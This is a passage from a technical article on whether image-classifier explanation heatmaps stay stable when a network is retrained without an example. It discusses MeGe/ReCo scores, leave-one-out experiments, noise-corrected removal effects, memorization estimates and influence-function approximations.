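| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

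Both scores rose for six of the seven methods, and most of the gains are far too large for rounding or a lucky split to explain. If ReCo used true rates, SmoothGrad's score of 0.90 would mean that the distance between two heatmaps alone could predict, with about 95% balanced accuracy, whether the networks contradicted each other.

MeGe rose most for RISE. Because RISE uses no gradients, its heatmaps should have changed little if the only change had been less noisy gradients. The constrained networks probably respond more similarly to masked images, although their RISE heatmaps may also contain less noise from the random choice of masks.

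Fel and colleagues conclude that 1-Lipschitz networks are a promising way to build predictors that people can explain and trust. However, the 1-Lipschitz network and the ResNet-18 they compare differ in more than the constraint. The 1-Lipschitz network has three convolutional layers and one final layer, with average pooling between them and none of ResNet-18's shortcut connections. If its filters are 3 by 3, it has about 140,000 weights, while the ResNet-18 has nearly 3 million. The smaller network has less capacity to memorize individual photographs, so retraining it may well give more similar heatmaps even without the constraint. The published comparison lacks the obvious control, which is the same small network trained without the constraint.

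Matching the accuracies doesn't solve this problem. A ResNet-18 can classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly with a good training recipe, so the ResNets in the comparison performed far below their potential. Their explanations might also have been less stable than those of well-trained ResNets.

There is also reason to doubt that the constraint could be the whole cause. Dividing the outputs of any 50-Lipschitz network by 50 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing the label it gives any image or the order in which a gradient heatmap ranks the pixels. A distance based on ranks therefore wouldn't change either. The constraint doesn't rule out unstable explanations by itself, so any benefit must depend on which networks training finds under it.

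The high ReCo scores might also reflect how simple the small network is. In a linear classifier, the gradient for the class "cat" is the same for every image. Retraining on slightly different data would barely change it, so MeGe would be close to 1. If each heatmap explains the class that its own network predicts, a network that predicts "cat" and one that predicts "dog" would produce very different fixed patterns, and ReCo would also be close to 1. But the heatmaps would contain no information about what was in a particular photograph. Although the three-layer network isn't linear, it may be closer to linear than ResNet-18 is. Comparing its Saliency heatmaps for different cat photographs would show whether they are mostly one fixed pattern.

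Fel and colleagues don't explain why Grad-CAM++ got worse, but the architecture may again be the cause. The small network has no activation function after its last convolutional layer, so the feature maps there can contain negative values. Grad-CAM++ divides by a term that includes the sum of a map's values, and negative values can bring this term close to zero. The weights would then be erratic and differ between networks. If this guess is right, the fall has nothing to do with how general the network's evidence is.

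### Later work on Lipschitz networks

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2023), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, offer a possible reason for the result besides the limit on the slope. They train 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. For a classifier, the two distributions could be all the photographs of cats and all the photographs of dogs. The transport plan then gives the direction in which to change each cat photograph to turn the cat distribution into the dog distribution.

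Serrurier and colleagues report that training with this loss improves classification and aligns the gradient with the direction of the transport plan. They also report that networks trained this way scale well to large problems, which experiments with three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 could not show.

If the gradient follows the transport plan, it depends on how two whole classes of images differ. One photograph among thousands is a tiny part of its class, so removing it should usually change the plan little. This would be another reason for stable heatmaps, separate from the scaling argument, because it comes from the loss and not just the constraint. The heatmap for an unusual photograph could still be unstable, because its best direction might depend on a few unusual neighbors. Measuring MeGe for the same constrained network with and without the transport loss would test this.

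This work isn't independent support for the 2022 comparison, because Fel is one of its authors and the comparison used Lipschitz software from Serrurier's earlier research. Fel also writes in his thesis that 1-Lipschitz networks tend to give explanations that agree with human reasoning. This benefit is separate from stability, since a heatmap can be stable under retraining and still highlight something no person would consider relevant.

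### Who has used the scores since

Other researchers cite MeGe and ReCo more often than they compute them. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes the two scores as a way to evaluate explanations across different subsets of the data, but proposes six other metrics. These use a trained model's predictions and explanations, so they do not require the five training runs.

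One of these metrics, rank consistency, compares explanations of different examples, which Fel and colleagues ruled out for photographs. For each feature, it finds the most common importance rank across the dataset, measures how far the feature's ranks differ from it on average, and divides by the range of the ranks. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that is high when the ranks hardly vary. If income is the most important feature for three loan applicants and the second most important for a fourth, the average deviation is 0.25 and the range is 1, so income scores 0.75.

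In tabular data, a column such as "income" means the same thing in every example, unlike a pixel position in an image. Researchers can therefore count how many examples have similar explanations without retraining the model. But this count doesn't show how many training examples the model needed to learn the pattern, which is what the removal test is meant to measure.

Another metric from Munoz and colleagues does involve refitting. They approximate the original model with a small decision tree, fit the tree to repeated random samples of the data, and check whether it keeps using the same features. Because the original model stays fixed, this tests whether the approximation is stable, not whether the original model would have learned the same thing from other data.

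No independent group appears to have published a replication of the five-fold experiments. A replication on CIFAR-10 would take fairly little compute, since the networks are small and the basic comparison needs only five of each kind. It could also show which distance and which ReCo formula produce the published scores. Fel says the code for computing the scores and reproducing the results is available in Xplique, which would be the natural place to start.

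## Removing exactly one example and allowing for training noise

The five-fold procedure leaves out a fifth of the data at a time, so it can't isolate the effect of a single photograph. Black and colleagues trained networks that each lacked exactly one example. They also trained networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. The second set shows how much heatmaps change from the seed alone.

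### Hundreds of networks that each lack one point

Black and colleagues used five tabular datasets, which cover German borrowers, Taiwanese borrowers, incomes in the US census (Adult), brain recordings of seizures, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They also used two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and microscope pictures of colorectal tissue. For each tabular dataset they trained 500 networks with different seeds and 500 that were each trained without one randomly drawn example. For each image dataset they trained 200 of each kind. The networks for a given dataset were about equally accurate. On Taiwanese Credit, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points.

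They then computed saliency maps for test points, this time keeping the sign of the gradient, and compared maps of the same point from two networks. As a baseline, they compared maps of different points from one network. The table gives the average rank correlations, with a range where the baseline differed between the two sets of networks.

| Dataset | Same point, one training point missing | Same point, different seeds | Different points, same network |
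|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.23–0.29 |
| German Credit | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Adult | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Warfarin | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.12–0.15 |

In all five tables, changing the seed altered the maps more than removing a point did. The effect of removing a point ranged from almost none on Warfarin to large on German Credit and Seizure. The architecture may matter more than the number of training examples. The German Credit and Seizure networks had three hidden layers, while the networks for the other three tables had one or two. German Credit has only about 700 training examples, so each one has more influence, but Seizure has nearly 8,000, more than Warfarin, and its maps were the least stable.

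The most important features changed as well. On German Credit, which has 61 features after one-hot encoding, two networks with different seeds shared on average 27% of their top five features, while two networks each trained without one point shared 49%. On Warfarin, the overlap was 67% with different seeds and 92% with one point missing.

Some of the disagreement between maps may arise because the networks predict different labels. In the paper's plots, each map explains the class that its own network predicts. In a two-class problem where the probabilities add up to 1, the gradients for the two classes are opposites, so two nearly identical networks that predict different classes would give maps with a correlation of about −1. If the correlations in the table use the same kind of map, this could matter on German Credit, where the 24 compared networks didn't all predict the same label for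 57% of test points when the seeds differed. It can't explain much of the disagreement on Seizure, where the figure was 6%.

On Fashion-MNIST, Black and colleagues also measured the structural similarity (SSIM) of saliency maps. Maps of the same garment from networks with different seeds scored 0.25, while maps of different garments from a single network scored 0.50, so the maps depended more on the network than on the garment. Training noise alone might therefore have produced Saliency's low MeGe on the same dataset in the five-fold experiments, although the two papers used different networks.

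For the tissue images, by contrast, removing one image out of 3,750 changed the maps about as much as changing the seed did. SSIM was 0.81 with one image missing and 0.82 with different seeds. These networks all started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which leaves less for the seed to change.

In all of these experiments, the missing point was random and the explained points came from the test set, so no network had trained on the points being explained. The results therefore can't show whether an explanation depends on the network having seen the explained example.

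Random removals are useful as a control. Removing one random borrower should barely change why a network approves a different borrower, but on German Credit the average distance $1 - \rho$ between two attribution maps computed after such removals was 0.41. A distance of 0.41 after removing the explained borrower would therefore not be evidence that the explanation depended on that borrower.

### How one deletion disturbs a whole training run

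Deleting an irrelevant example can change so much because it alters the batches used in training. Suppose a network trains on 50,000 images in random order, 100 at a time. If someone deletes the panda photograph, every image after it moves up one place, so the first image of each later batch moves into the batch before it. Many shuffling routines cause more disruption, because the same seed puts 49,999 images in a completely different order from 50,000.

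The two runs have slightly different weights after the first batch that differs. From then on they compute their gradients at different points, and the difference can grow. If it grew by 1% per step, it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Real training doesn't amplify differences at a constant rate, but a network has many good solutions, and a tiny early difference can be enough to change which one it reaches. The two final networks may then rely on different features, even though the panda photograph did little more than cause that early difference.

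Keeping the seed fixed therefore doesn't remove training noise. Black and colleagues held other randomness fixed when they removed a point, but they don't say whether the remaining points kept their places in the batches. Accidental changes to the batches probably affected their one-point correlations a good deal.

The same problem affects research on how training examples influence predictions. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that noise from initialization and batch composition often hides the influence of a single training example. Pairs of training and test examples with a consistent influence across runs were rare, and the paper recommends trusting influence estimates only for those pairs. The removal test may work better, because an example usually affects a network's output on itself more than its output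 on other examples.

We can ask how a typical network trained without the panda photograph would explain it, or how this particular network would have explained it if the photograph had been left out of training. *MAGIC* (2025) draws this distinction for predictions and points out that when training involves chance, data attribution methods can only predict the average behavior of a retrained network. The second question makes sense only if the initial weights, batch order and other random choices stay fixed, so that "this network without the photograph" refers to a single network.

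### Deleting an example without moving the others

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the true effects of removing single training examples under unusually tight control, to check a method that estimates those effects with less computation. They trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 text sequences, and chose 50 of these at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for a total of $50 \times 51 = 2{,}550$ training runs.

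Within each seed, all 51 runs shared the same initial weights, the same order of examples and the same division into batches of eight. Li and colleagues deleted a sequence by removing it from its batch, which shrank to seven, and leaving every other batch unchanged. Each run went through the data three times, or 384 batches, so a run with a deletion differed from its partner in only three batches.

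They also turned off dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout could have undone the control, because a batch of seven examples can use fewer random numbers than a batch of eight and so change what gets switched off in every later batch. They used deterministic algorithms because graphics processors can otherwise add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounding.

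Removing a sequence may still slightly increase the weight of the others in its batch. If the code averages the loss over each batch, as is usual, the seven remaining sequences each count for 1/7 instead of 1/8 in that step, which is 14% more. Still dividing the summed loss by eight would avoid this. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* does the equivalent in its mathematical model of training, where lowering an example's weight leaves the weights of the others in its batch unchanged.

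The benefit of sharing a seed depends on how similar the paired runs remain. Suppose some measurement varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2$, and its values in the two runs of a pair have correlation $c$. Then the difference between the two runs has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-c)$$

With $c = 0.9$, ten pairs of runs that share a seed give as precise an average as a hundred pairs of unrelated runs. If the small initial difference grows until the runs have nothing in common, $c$ falls to zero and sharing a seed no longer improves precision. Even with all their controls, Li and colleagues averaged over 50 seeds to reduce the noise.

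This work measured the change in the model's loss on other pieces of text, not in any feature attribution. But the design would apply directly to heatmaps.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose that someone trains several predictors with the panda photograph and several without it, and computes a heatmap of the photograph from each. The control for the five-fold procedure subtracted only the seen-seen distances, because each photograph had only one unseen predictor. With several predictors of both kinds, one can subtract the average of the mean distances within the two groups, which gives a noise-corrected removal effect:

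$$E = \bar d_{\text{seen, unseen}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{\text{seen, seen}} + \bar d_{\text{unseen, unseen}}\right)$$

If the mean distance is 0.30 between the groups, 0.25 among the seen heatmaps and 0.27 among the unseen ones, the effect is

$$0.30 - \frac{0.25 + 0.27}{2} = 0.04$$

Most of the 0.30 distance is therefore noise. Statisticians call $2E$ the energy distance between two groups. Using it for the removal test is a suggestion, not an established procedure.

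With the distance $1 - \rho$, the effect has a simple geometric meaning. Replace the scores in a heatmap with their ranks, subtract the mean rank, and divide by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a standardized rank map $z$ of length 1. The rank correlation between two heatmaps is the dot product of their standardized maps, so

$$1 - \rho(a,b) = 1 - z_a \cdot z_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_a - z_b\|^2$$

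Let $\mu_s$ be the average standardized map over all possible seen predictors and $\mu_u$ the average over all unseen ones. For independent runs, the expected dot product of two maps is the dot product of their averages. The expected distance is therefore $1 - \mu_s \cdot \mu_u$ between the groups, $1 - \|\mu_s\|^2$ among the seen maps and $1 - \|\mu_u\|^2$ among the unseen ones. Putting these into the formula gives

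$$\mathbb{E}[E] = (1 - \mu_s\cdot\mu_u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 - \|\mu_s\|^2 - \|\mu_u\|^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_s - \mu_u\|^2$$

So the effect is half the squared distance between the average seen map and the average unseen map. If removing the photograph doesn't change the average map, the expected effect is zero, no matter how noisy the individual heatmaps are. A single estimate can still be slightly negative by chance. The result doesn't hold for $1 - |\rho|$, the distance that Fel and colleagues describe, which is another reason to drop the absolute value.

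The same three distances also give the correlation between the two average maps. In the example, $\mu_s \cdot \mu_u = 0.70$, $\|\mu_s\|^2 = 0.75$ and $\|\mu_u\|^2 = 0.73$, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.70}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.73}} \approx 0.95$$

A seen and an unseen heatmap correlate at only 0.70, but the correlation is 0.95 after correcting for training noise. The corrected correlation is probably easier to interpret than an effect of 0.04.

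If the runs come in pairs that share a seed, as in the design of Li and colleagues, the between-group average has to leave out same-seed pairs. Two runs with the same seed resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the photograph, which would make the effect look too small. Leaving them out doesn't waste the pairing. Let $D_i$ be the seen map minus the unseen map for seed $i$. With $n$ seeds, the corrected effect is then exactly

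$$E = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} D_i \cdot D_j$$

Each $D_i$ is small if the paired runs stayed close together. The products are positive on average only if removing the photograph moves the heatmap in a similar direction across seeds.

This version also allows a simple significance test. If the photograph makes no difference, swapping "seen" and "unseen" within a seed changes only the sign of $D_i$, so one can try every combination of signs and count how often the effect is at least as large as the observed one. Flipping all the signs at once doesn't change the size of the effect, so five seeds give 16 distinct arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. Six seeds lower it to about 0.03, so a result at the usual 5% level requires at least six.

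### When removal makes heatmaps less certain

Removing a training example can affect a model's predictions without changing their average much. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* gives an example from a small regression task with one input variable. Removing one training point shifts the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifts the average only modestly but makes the predictions vary far more from run to run, so a measure based on averages would largely miss that point's effect.

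The corrected effect has a similar weakness. Suppose that removing the panda photograph leaves the underlying pattern unchanged, but raises the mean distance among heatmaps from 0.10 to 0.50. The average maps point in the same direction and have lengths of $\sqrt{0.9}$ and $\sqrt{0.5}$, so the effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{0.9} - \sqrt{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 0.03$$

The corrected effect looks negligible, even though explanations of the photograph vary much more among networks trained without it than among networks trained with it. Calling such an explanation stable would be a mistake. Reports of the corrected effect should also include the two within-group distances, which show this change directly.

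### Averaging heatmaps over many networks

Black and colleagues took another approach to noise, which was to average the maps of several networks. They report that this doubled the agreement between maps on average, on their main measures, and that agreement rose linearly with the number of networks, up to the 20 they tried. It can't rise linearly forever, since a correlation can't exceed 1. If each map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, and two single maps have correlation $r$, then two averages of $n$ maps each have correlation

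$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Given the 0.25 for German Credit with different seeds, the formula predicts 0.63 for five networks, 0.83 for fifteen, and little improvement with more.

They also tested "selective" ensembles, which give no answer when the vote between the two leading labels is too close. At their 5% significance level, an ensemble of five networks can never give an answer, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks agreed with each other whenever they both gave a label. Abstaining also made the maps more stable, partly because it left out the hardest cases. The gain was mainly on German Credit, where ensembles of 15 networks with different seeds abstained on about a fifth of the test points.

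Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argued that some of this instability is unavoidable for single models. They study rankings of features by overall importance to a model, but the argument is also relevant to explanations of single inputs. Take two strongly correlated features, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Among equally good models, some will rely more on income and others more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put income first for some and second for others, so it changes with retraining. A ranking that always puts income first is wrong for half of the models. The only stable alternative is to rank the two features as tied. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

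Their remedy is to average SHAP values over independently trained models, and they recommend at least 25. The number needed depends on the features. If two features differ in average importance by $\Delta$, and this difference varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, they give the minimum as

$$M_{\min} = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil$$

A gap of a third of the standard deviation requires 25 models, and a gap of a tenth requires 271. If the features are equally important, no number of models is enough to rank them.

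The panda's eyes and ears may be interchangeable in the same way, so in the removal test a single seen network and a single unseen one can differ purely by chance. Averages over many networks would then show both features in both groups, and the corrected effect would be close to zero.

Summaries of many scores can also be stable when individual heatmaps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a way to find the parts of images where classifiers rely on shortcuts. The method divides images into regions and correlates the regions' attribution scores. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 networks with different seeds, two of their three kinds of correlation stayed highly stable and the third was only slightly less so, even though the heatmaps varied. They removed no data, so this is evidence about training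 noise alone.

Averaging requires extra training, and the average map may not apply to the network that someone actually uses, because it describes what a learning algorithm tends to produce from a dataset. A bank that has to explain one network's decision can't simply present the average explanation of 25 others.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

A limited literature search found no experiment that removes only the explained example, retrains the model with several seeds and compares the heatmaps, though one may exist.

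Li and colleagues' design would fill the gap. Someone could choose 50 training photographs from CIFAR-10, some typical and some odd or mislabeled. For each of 20 seeds, they would train 51 small networks, one on all the data and 50 that each leave out one of the photographs. At five minutes each, the 1,020 runs would take 85 hours on one graphics processor.

The design also provides a control for irrelevant deletions without training any more networks. Suppose the panda is one of the 50 photographs. The networks that lack one of the other 49 were all trained on the panda, so they show how much its heatmap changes when an unrelated photograph is removed. If removing the panda made no special difference, there would be a one in 50 chance that its removal changed the panda's heatmap more than any of the other 49 removals did.

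With 20 seeds, testing all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 this way would take about a million training runs.

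## Estimating the effect of removal without one retraining per example

An exact test of all $m$ training examples takes $m+1$ training runs, one on the full training set and one without each example. Averaging out training noise multiplies this by the number of seeds. There are two ways to reduce the number of runs. One is to train predictors on random subsets of the data and use each of them to test every example. The other is to train a single predictor and use calculus to estimate how removing each example would have changed it.

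### Random subsets instead of single removals

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used random subsets to measure memorization. They define the memorization of a training example as the amount by which its presence raises the probability of a correct prediction on it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \Pr\big[A(D)(x) = y\big] - \Pr\big[A(D \setminus \{(x,y)\})(x) = y\big]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. If 98% of networks trained with a photograph label it correctly and only 8% of those trained without it do, its memorization is the difference, 0.9.

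Estimating this directly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes on the order of 100 runs per example, or five million for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, 4,000 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 image is in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of about 1,200. The estimate is the share of the 2,800 that label the image correctly minus the share of the 1,200 that do. The same 4,000 runs give an estimate for every image, because each network is a seen predictor for 70% of the images and an unseen predictor for the rest. By their error bound, the standard error is at most

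$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1200} + \tfrac{1}{2800}} \approx 0.035$$

Memorization was common. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled.

In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Removing all the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%. So an explanation that depends on a single training image may still rest on evidence that helps the model classify new images.

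### Removal effects from the same kind of networks

Feldman and Zhang compared labels, but the same design would work for heatmaps. For each photograph, we would compute a heatmap from every network, group the heatmaps by whether the network had trained on that photograph, and calculate the noise-corrected removal effect from the distances between and within the two groups. All the heatmaps should explain the photograph's correct class, even if a network predicts another, so that the effect doesn't include differences that come from explaining different classes.

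A hundred networks might be enough for this, since each photograph would then have about 70 seen and 30 unseen heatmaps. If the mean distance is 0.25 among the seen heatmaps and 0.27 among the unseen ones, noise alone adds only

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{0.25}{70} + \tfrac{0.27}{30}\right) \approx 0.006$$

to half the squared distance between the two average maps, and the correction removes even that on average. With RISE at 1,000 masks, heatmaps of 50,000 photographs from 100 networks would need five billion runs of a network, but testing only a few hundred photographs would avoid most of this cost.

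In the five-fold procedure, only one model is trained without a given photograph, and that model also lacks the rest of the fold. With random subsets, many models are trained without the photograph, and each lacks a different set of other photographs. The effects of these other omissions largely average out, as other differences between patients do in a randomized trial.

The result still isn't quite the strict removal effect, because every network is trained without a random 30% of the data. Suppose the panda photograph has one near-duplicate in the training set, and either picture is enough to produce the same heatmap. Removing only the panda photograph from the full dataset then wouldn't change the heatmap. But 30% of the networks trained without the photograph also lack the duplicate, so their average heatmap moves 30% of the way to the heatmap of a network that has neither picture. Because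 the corrected effect is a squared distance, it would be 9% of what it would be if the duplicate didn't exist.

This may be an advantage, because an explanation that rests on two photographs is hardly general. With two duplicates, the chance that both are missing is 9%, and with three, the chance that all are missing is under 3%, so the effect shrinks as support grows. The strict test would give zero in all these cases.

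Feldman and Zhang also tried training a ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This reduced training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization was in the lower layers, which had already trained on every image. A removal test that retrains only the last layer could therefore make heatmaps look stable even if they aren't.

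### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. Let $\theta$ be the predictor's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ its loss on an example $z = (x,y)$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples, including any penalty on large weights.

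Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

For small $\epsilon$ the parameters barely move, so $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)$ is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H(\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ is the original minimum. Dropping terms in $\epsilon^2$ leaves

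$$\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Koh and Liang then use the chain rule to get the change in the loss on a test example. Applying it to the attribution instead gives an estimate of the removal effect:

$$\Phi(\theta_-,x) - \Phi(\hat\theta,x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \theta}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

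where $\theta_-$ are the parameters after removal.

The loss gradient on the right is the example's pull on the parameters. It is large if the predictor still fits the example badly and zero if it fits perfectly. The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move in response. If moving them in some direction would reduce accuracy on many of the other examples, the Hessian is large in that direction and its inverse is small, so the parameters move little. The remaining factor, $\partial\Phi/\partial\theta$, contains the rate at which each pixel's score changes with each parameter, so it converts the change in the parameters into a change in the heatmap.

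A network with three million parameters has a Hessian with nine trillion entries, which is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by solving for $H^{-1}\nabla L$ iteratively, using only products of the Hessian with vectors. We can also avoid writing out $\partial\Phi/\partial\theta$ by moving the parameters slightly in the direction of $H^{-1}\nabla L$, recomputing the heatmap and scaling up the difference.

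Activation functions can cause a further problem for gradient heatmaps. The common ReLU function outputs zero for negative inputs and has a corner at zero, so a network's gradient jumps when one of its units switches on or off, and a derivative misses such jumps. Koh and Liang had a similar problem with a support vector machine, whose loss also has a corner. Influence functions considerably overestimated the effects of removal until Koh and Liang smoothed the corner for the calculation, which brought the correlation with retraining to 0.95. Smoothing the ReLUs might help with heatmaps in the same way.

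### Leverage and the missing factor

In the four-example ridge regression, the estimate can be compared with the exact answer. The seen predictor outputs 2 for the fourth example, whose correct value is 3, so its error is $r = 1$. The influence function predicts that removing the example changes the weights by

$$-G^{-1}x\, r = (-0.11,\, -0.44)$$

The true change is $-G^{-1}x\,e = (-0.25, -1)$, where $e = 2.25$ is the left-out error. The estimate has the right direction but less than half the true size, because it uses the error of a predictor fitted with the example included.

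The example's leverage measures how far that adaptation goes:

$$h = x^\top G^{-1} x$$

If someone raised the example's correct value by 1 and refitted the model, its output for the example would rise by $h$. In ridge regression, $h$ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the exact formula $w - w_- = G^{-1}x\,e$ by $x^\top$ gives $e - r = he$, so

$$r = (1-h)\,e$$

The influence function therefore captures a fraction $1-h$ of the true effect. For the fourth example, $h = 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9$, and the fraction is $4/9$. Adding copies of the example reduces its leverage and improves the estimate:

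| Copies of the $(1,1)$ example | Leverage of one copy | True fall in second weight | Predicted fall | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.286 | 0.184 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 91% |

The estimate is therefore least accurate for an example whose evidence no other example supports, which is the kind of case the removal test should detect. If the leverage were 0.99, the estimate would capture only 1% of the effect.

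*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction that, in models of this kind, amounts to dividing the estimate by $1-h$. This gives the exact change in ridge regression. In logistic regression it is an approximation, and the leverage becomes $p(1-p)\,x^\top H^{-1}x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss. In tests on logistic regression for images, text and sound, plain influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal, and more so when there were few examples relative to the number of parameters. The corrected estimates came close to those from retraining.

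One of their experiments resembles the removal test. They added a mislabeled image to the training data, such as a car labeled "truck", and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that same image. Plain influence functions again underestimated the change, and the corrected version was much closer. But the model was a logistic regression on features from a fixed network, so the experiment couldn't capture any memorization in the network.

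Avoiding retraining can save a lot of time in such models. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) gives an example from work for the Ariel space mission, where the model's output layer is a ridge regression. It puts the calculation for five folds of 6,810 training points each at 75 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for retraining without each point. With the hidden layer fixed, dividing by $1-h$ would give the exact leave-one-out weights with almost no extra computation.

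### How well the estimates match retraining in deep networks

In Koh and Liang's test on a neural network, the predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training images. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it starting from the trained parameters instead of from scratch. This keeps the new network close to the old one and avoids most of the training noise in an ordinary removal test.

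Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list the assumptions that larger networks break. The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. For these networks, training usually stops before a minimum, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The standard remedy, damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, but this moves the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

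Damping most distorts the estimates for features that few examples contain. In the four-example model, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of $G$ changes the predicted weight change from $(-0.11,-0.44)$ to $(-0.12,-0.29)$. The estimate for the second feature, which only one example contains, shrinks by a third, while the estimate for the first hardly changes. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that leaving out such weakly constrained directions in real networks made the estimates agree less with retraining. Stopping the iterative calculation early acts like extra damping.

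The improved calculation reached a rank correlation of around 0.5 with retraining in many settings, and often 0.6 when estimates from several networks were averaged. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC, a widely used approximation. These figures come from networks trained on random halves of the data, so they measure how well the methods predict the combined effect of removing thousands of examples.

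For single examples, the most direct evidence comes from 2,550 training runs by Li and colleagues. For each of 487 validation texts, they ranked 50 removed training sequences by predicted and by actual effect on the loss. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for their method and 0.36 for an earlier one. Some of the shortfall may come from noise that remained after averaging over 50 seeds. The effect in the removal test might also be easier to predict, since it is an example's effect on itself. Still, a correlation of 0.40 is too low to tell whether one heatmap would survive retraining, though the predictions could still help someone choose which photographs to test by retraining.

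### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* computes the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to every example's weight, without using the Hessian. It fixes the seed and the order of the data, then works backward through each training step. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, *MAGIC*'s predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

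The derivative is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight. In the four-example model it would still give a change of $-0.44$ in the model's second weight instead of $-1$, so high accuracy on random subsets and test images doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of an unusual example's effect on itself. The method also requires smooth training, in which small changes to example weights have predictable effects. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the estimates depends on the training recipe.

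Compute is a bigger obstacle for the removal test. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such derivative takes about as much compute as a training run and predicts how removing any subset of the data would change one output. The removal test instead requires predicting how removing one photograph would change a whole heatmap. Testing 50,000 photographs would take at least 50,000 of these calculations, each for a single number, such as the total score of the eye patches. Retraining 50,000 times would take about as much compute and give complete heatmaps.

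### Which training examples support an explanation

The calculation is better suited to finding which training photographs give the panda's eye patches their score. One backward pass would estimate every photograph's influence on that score. This comes closer to counting the supporting examples than removing the panda photograph does.

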